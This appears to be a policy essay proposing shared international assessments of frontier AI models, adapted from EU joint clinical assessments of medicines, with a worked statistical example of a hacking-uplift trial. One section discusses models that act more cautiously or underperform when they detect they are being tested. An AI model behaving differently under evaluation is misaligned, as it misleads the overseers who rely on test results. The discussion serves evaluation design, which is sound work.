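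Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, proposed something close to the division between assessment and appraisal. They suggested that the British institute and the EU's AI Office "mutually recognise evaluation results" but set risk thresholds "according to domestic priorities and risk tolerance". They listed these ideas in a table without explaining how recognition would work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) was more optimistic about shared thresholds, but only among like-minded countries, because thresholds reflect values and risk appetite.

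The closest published proposal is *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026). Every developer's report to the AI Office would include a standard summary of the model version, the testers' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read the summary and apply its own threshold without ordering another test. Christoph deliberately stops short of proposing full mutual recognition. He argues that the format would spread because it would be cheaper for developers than writing several reports. Countries that want to build their own AI industry might still prefer their own system, even if it cost more.

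Christoph draws on *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a group of independent researchers to keep EU evaluation standards up to date. The paper uses "portability" in a narrower sense, for software that lets one organization easily run another's test. Such software would help an institute repeat a test, but not decide whether it needed to.

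Other organizations with a stake in the outcome also support shared methods. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, a standards effort meant to help institutions in different countries trust each other's work. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) argues that independent evaluation is far more valuable if it works across borders. Fathom, a nonprofit, campaigns for the kind of private evaluators that the FRONTIER Act would license.

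A common format would help, but it does not determine what gets tested. Under Christoph's plan, the regulator in Canberra might receive a clear summary and find that nobody had tested what it was worried about.

### One scope for several governments

The EU's procedure for medicines deals with this problem by asking countries for their questions first. No government has proposed such a procedure for AI, but the four parts of a PICO adapt fairly easily. The population becomes the threat actor, the kind of person who might misuse the model. The intervention becomes a particular version of the model, with its safeguards, tools and elicitation. The comparator is what the same person could use without that model, and the outcome is what the testers measure.

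Suppose four countries worry that a new model could help criminals break into hospital networks. Their institutes reply to a survey, and the assessors merge the replies into three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked by | Countries A and B | Country C | Country D |
| Threat actor | Novice with eight hours | Novice with eight hours | Experienced gang with two weeks |
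| Model and elicitation | Public version, with a short lesson in using it | Public version, with a short lesson in using it | Safeguards removed, 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Comparator | Internet without AI | Internet and the best free model | The gang's usual tools |
| Outcome | Share who break into a test network | Share who break into a test network | Time until the break-in |

Country C's question matters because restricting a new model achieves little if criminals can already download one that is just as helpful. Country C's comparator will also change quickly, as somebody may release a better free model before the assessors finish. Countries A and B want to know the total effect of adding AI, so the testers have to keep the comparison group from using chatbots and the AI answers that search engines now show.

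Specifying a threat actor in writing would force each government to say how it thinks the harm would happen. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the international network had not settled in early 2026 whether evaluations should start from such a theory of harm. Some tests, such as those on public benchmarks, do not measure a risk and could stay outside the joint procedure.

Threats change more slowly than models do, so governments could review the questions twice a year instead of writing new ones for every model, which would save weeks of work. But the existing questions might not cover a model's unexpected ability, so countries would need the right to add questions at short notice.

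### The dossier, the assessors and the report

The developer would submit one dossier for all four countries. The dossier would identify the exact model version, describe its safeguards, and include the developer's own tests relevant to the three questions, with settings and logs, whether or not the results were favourable. Paskov and colleagues would also ask for evidence that the test questions had not leaked into the model's training data. The JCA's rules for incomplete dossiers could apply unchanged.

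The participating governments, not the developer, would choose two institutes from different countries as assessor and co-assessor, so at least one would come from outside the developer's home country. They would have to do more than their counterparts in medicine, who mainly review a company's evidence. Running a model again costs far less than running another drug trial, so the assessor could carry out the main test itself. The co-assessor could grade the results separately and rerun a sample of the test.

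The other institutes and the developer could comment on the draft within the same limits as in a JCA, and the report would include any remaining scientific disagreement.

The report would give the size of each effect, how certain that estimate is, and what the testers did not try. It could not call the model safe, dangerous or acceptable. Members of the international network already agree that evaluators should report each test separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. Separate results would let country D read the answer to question 3 and ignore the rest.

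### Fifty novices with the model and fifty without

For question 1, the assessors recruit 100 novices and divide them at random into two equal groups. One group may use the internet without AI, and 12 of its 50 members (24%) break into the test network. The other group may also use the new model, and 21 of 50 (42%) succeed. The model's apparent effect is 18 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be chance, since one group may have happened to get more talented people. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the assessors repeated the study with new volunteers:

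- **Without the model:** 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50 = 0.003648
- **With the model:** 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 50 = 0.004872
- **Standard error:** √(0.003648 + 0.004872) = 0.0923, or 9.23 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 18.09 points, either side of the 18-point estimate, so it runs from about −0.1 to 36.1 points. The model may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

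Both countries accept every number in the report but reach different decisions. Country A takes a precautionary approach, and its law allows a model only if the evidence rules out an increase of more than 10 points. The top of the interval is 36.1, so country A restricts the model. Country B restricts a model only once someone has demonstrated harm, which means the whole interval must be above zero. The interval starts just below zero, so country B allows the model and perhaps asks for a larger study.

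People who write about AI policy disagree in much the same way. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast two positions: Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and suggests randomized trials with non-experts as convincing evidence, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. A trial cannot settle this disagreement over which side should have to prove its case.

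Country B would also have restricted the model if one more person had succeeded with it, because the interval would then have run from 1.8 to 38.2. Reporting only "no significant effect" would hide how close the decision was, which is a good reason to publish the interval and the raw counts.

The number of volunteers affects the two countries differently. If 12 of the 50 people in each group had succeeded, the interval would still reach 16.7 points, so country A would restrict a model that showed no effect. At the same success rate, it would take about 140 people per group to bring the top of the interval below 10 points. Country B could instead miss a real effect. If the model's true effect is 18 points, a study with 50 people per group has only about an even chance of detecting it.

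A small study therefore favours restriction in country A and release in country B. Paskov and colleagues want standards for sample size and statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but even this technical choice can influence each country's decision. Governments should agree on the sample size along with the questions, before they know which decision a small study would favour.

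More data would lead the two countries to the same decision in this case. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 27 points. Country B would then consider an effect demonstrated, and country A still could not rule out a large one, so both would restrict the model.

Countries A and B might disagree again over things the trial never measured. Country A's hospitals may run old software and have poor backups, while country B's could recover from an attack in an hour. The joint report could not include these national differences, just as the report on tovorafenib could not estimate the number of patients in Germany.

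### Speed

The first JCA took 13 to 14 months from its start to the Coordination Group's endorsement. AI advances much faster than medicine. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

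At one doubling every 3.6 months, 13 months gives 13 ÷ 3.6 = 3.61 doublings, which is growth by a factor of about 12 (2^3.61). Over 14 months, the factor is about 15.

| Length of the assessment | Doublings | Growth in the best models' time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.28 | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2-fold |
| 13 months | 3.61 | 12-fold |
| 14 months | 3.89 | 15-fold |

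These figures describe the best models available at each date. METR measures mostly software tasks, so the help a model gives to a novice hacker may grow at a different rate. A competitor's release of a stronger model does not change the assessed model, so a report on it could still be correct after 14 months, though most of its users might have switched to other models by then.

People can get more out of a model over time even if the model itself doesn't change. In the British institute's hacking tests, a larger token budget alone let one model complete tasks six times as long. Better scaffolds could have a similar effect after the assessors finish. A report on an unchanged model can therefore become too optimistic, though probably not by a factor of 12 in a year.

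An AI assessment should not take 13 months. The JCA has to wait for the EMA, and the company usually gets 100 days to write its dossier, whereas an AI developer will have much of its evidence by the time it releases a model. If governments had settled the questions in advance, 12 weeks might be enough, with two weeks to check the dossier, eight for testing and two for comments. The frontier would grow about 1.7-fold in that time.

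Three months is still too long for a government that wants to decide before release. The assessors could run automated tests during a month of early access, report those results, and add the volunteer trial later. This would suit country B better than country A, which would have to choose between blocking the model for two more months and allowing it on incomplete evidence.

### Updates after testing

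A developer may change a model the week after the report comes out. Assessors could not keep up if every change required a new assessment, but without any reassessment the report would soon describe a version no longer in use.

Governments could agree in advance on events that trigger new tests. A new model version would need a new assessment unless the developer could show that nothing relevant had changed. New tools or weaker safeguards would require repeating only the tests whose results they might affect. The release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would be a major change because anyone could then remove its safeguards. Developers could release urgent fixes at once, with new tests afterwards, as under the EUCC.

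Other triggers come from outside the developer. Someone may publish a way around the safeguards, or a serious incident may show that the tests missed something. A better free model might make country C's comparator obsolete. Whoever learns of such an event should have to warn all the participating governments within days. Each report could also expire after six months unless the assessors renewed it.

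None of this works if developers fail to report their changes, and they will not always know which ones matter. Assessors could rerun a few automated tests every month on the public version. If the scores changed suddenly, they would know to ask the developer why, since the scores alone would not show the cause.

### Secret methods and security interests

Governments will not share all of their tests. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that government institutes have national security information that developers lack, and a test based on that information could reveal it. Adan, Guest and Araujo note that institutes may also keep their best elicitation techniques to themselves, because others could use them to build more powerful systems. Developers that now accept testing voluntarily might refuse if they knew the results would be shared with other governments.

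A joint assessment could leave out the secret tests. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep evaluations of sensitive security threats separate. Countries that already exchange intelligence could put the results in a confidential annex, and other countries would treat the joint result as a minimum. This is workable, but the joint report may be least informative about the worst risks.

Outsiders cannot tell how much they are missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because much of the relevant law is unpublished, so finding no published rule does not show that none exists.

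Keeping tests secret from developers is easier. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has commented on a draft EU rule that would forbid developers from tracking the Commission's evaluations. A leak would be more likely if several institutes held the same tasks, so they could share the method and each keep some tasks of their own.

### Developers in a few countries

Belfield expects international rules to concern only five to ten companies. Their home governments could restrict foreign testers' access to an unreleased model or pressure their own institutes, and most other countries would have to accept what they were given. Trager and colleagues also warn that states without leading companies might use inspections to learn industrial secrets.

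Developers want customers abroad, so a group of countries with a large combined market could press for access by refusing any model that their assessors had not been able to test. This would apply Trager's idea of conditional market access on a smaller scale. The EU can already demand access to a model. A small country on its own has little leverage, so it has more to gain from a joint assessment than the United States does.

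Market access does not help other governments with a model that a developer keeps for internal use. In that case, they depend on the home government's goodwill, and no assessment procedure can change that.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may act more cautiously, or perform worse, if something in its instructions reveals that it is in a test. The result would then be a poor guide to what the model does for real users. This is a serious problem for all AI evaluation, but it is not a good argument against sharing assessments, since ten national tests could be wrong in the same way as one joint test.

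Sharing could make things worse if all the institutes used one familiar set-up that models learned to recognize. It could also help, because institutes that pool their money can build more realistic tests and compare the results with records of ordinary use. The trial with novices has an advantage here because real people type their own questions to the public version of the model. The report should describe how the assessors checked whether the model recognized that it was being tested, or state that they did not check.

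Even a well-run test cannot prove a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify that a model is safe. This is another reason to leave a verdict out of a joint report, because a foreign minister might read "passed" as a guarantee.

### Weak evaluators

If the assessors do poor work, every country that relies on them makes the same mistake. Institutes differ greatly in resources. The British one reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes its American counterpart as having substantially fewer resources. Private evaluators' contracts with developers often limit what they may disclose.

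Governments could have an institute's work observed before they rely on it, as chemical regulators do with the bodies that monitor laboratories. Many governments already belong to a related system, in which national accreditation bodies sign international recognition arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes signing such an arrangement among its measures of a country's readiness for cross-border cooperation. These arrangements could provide a framework, but accreditation for ordinary laboratory work is little evidence of skill in red-teaming.

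Relying only on the strongest institutes would keep the others weak. In their study of joint testing, Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs freedom of judgment, the ability to run and repeat tests, and continuity. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but no publicly documented computing power dedicated to its work. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the resources they needed were never more than partly independent.

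A joint assessment could pair a strong institute with a less experienced one and give both direct access to the model. The less experienced institute would keep the tools and data afterwards. This arrangement would slow the first few assessments, and some governments might not want to wait.

### Fewer independent repeats

Singapore's institute caught the error in its mathematics score only because others had run the same test. If every government had relon a single assessment, they might all have received the wrong score. Thurnherr and colleagues likewise see value in having institutes interpret the same evaluation separately when the methods are uncertain.

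But having each country repeat the trial is an inefficient way to find errors, and it can leave every country with weak evidence. If ten governments each ran the trial with 100 novices, they would need 1,000 volunteers in total, and each government would have only about an even chance of detecting an 18-point effect. A single trial with 400 volunteers would detect it about 97% of the time.

A second institute provides most of the protection against mistakes. If each institute makes a serious, unnoticed error in one assessment out of ten, two working independently will both be wrong in only one out of a hundred. A third would reduce this to one in a thousand, and a tenth would add almost nothing. The risk is higher if the institutes use the same software, because they will share its faults. The co-assessor should therefore use its own software, and governments could have an institute that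 has not seen the first result repeat a few randomly chosen assessments in full.
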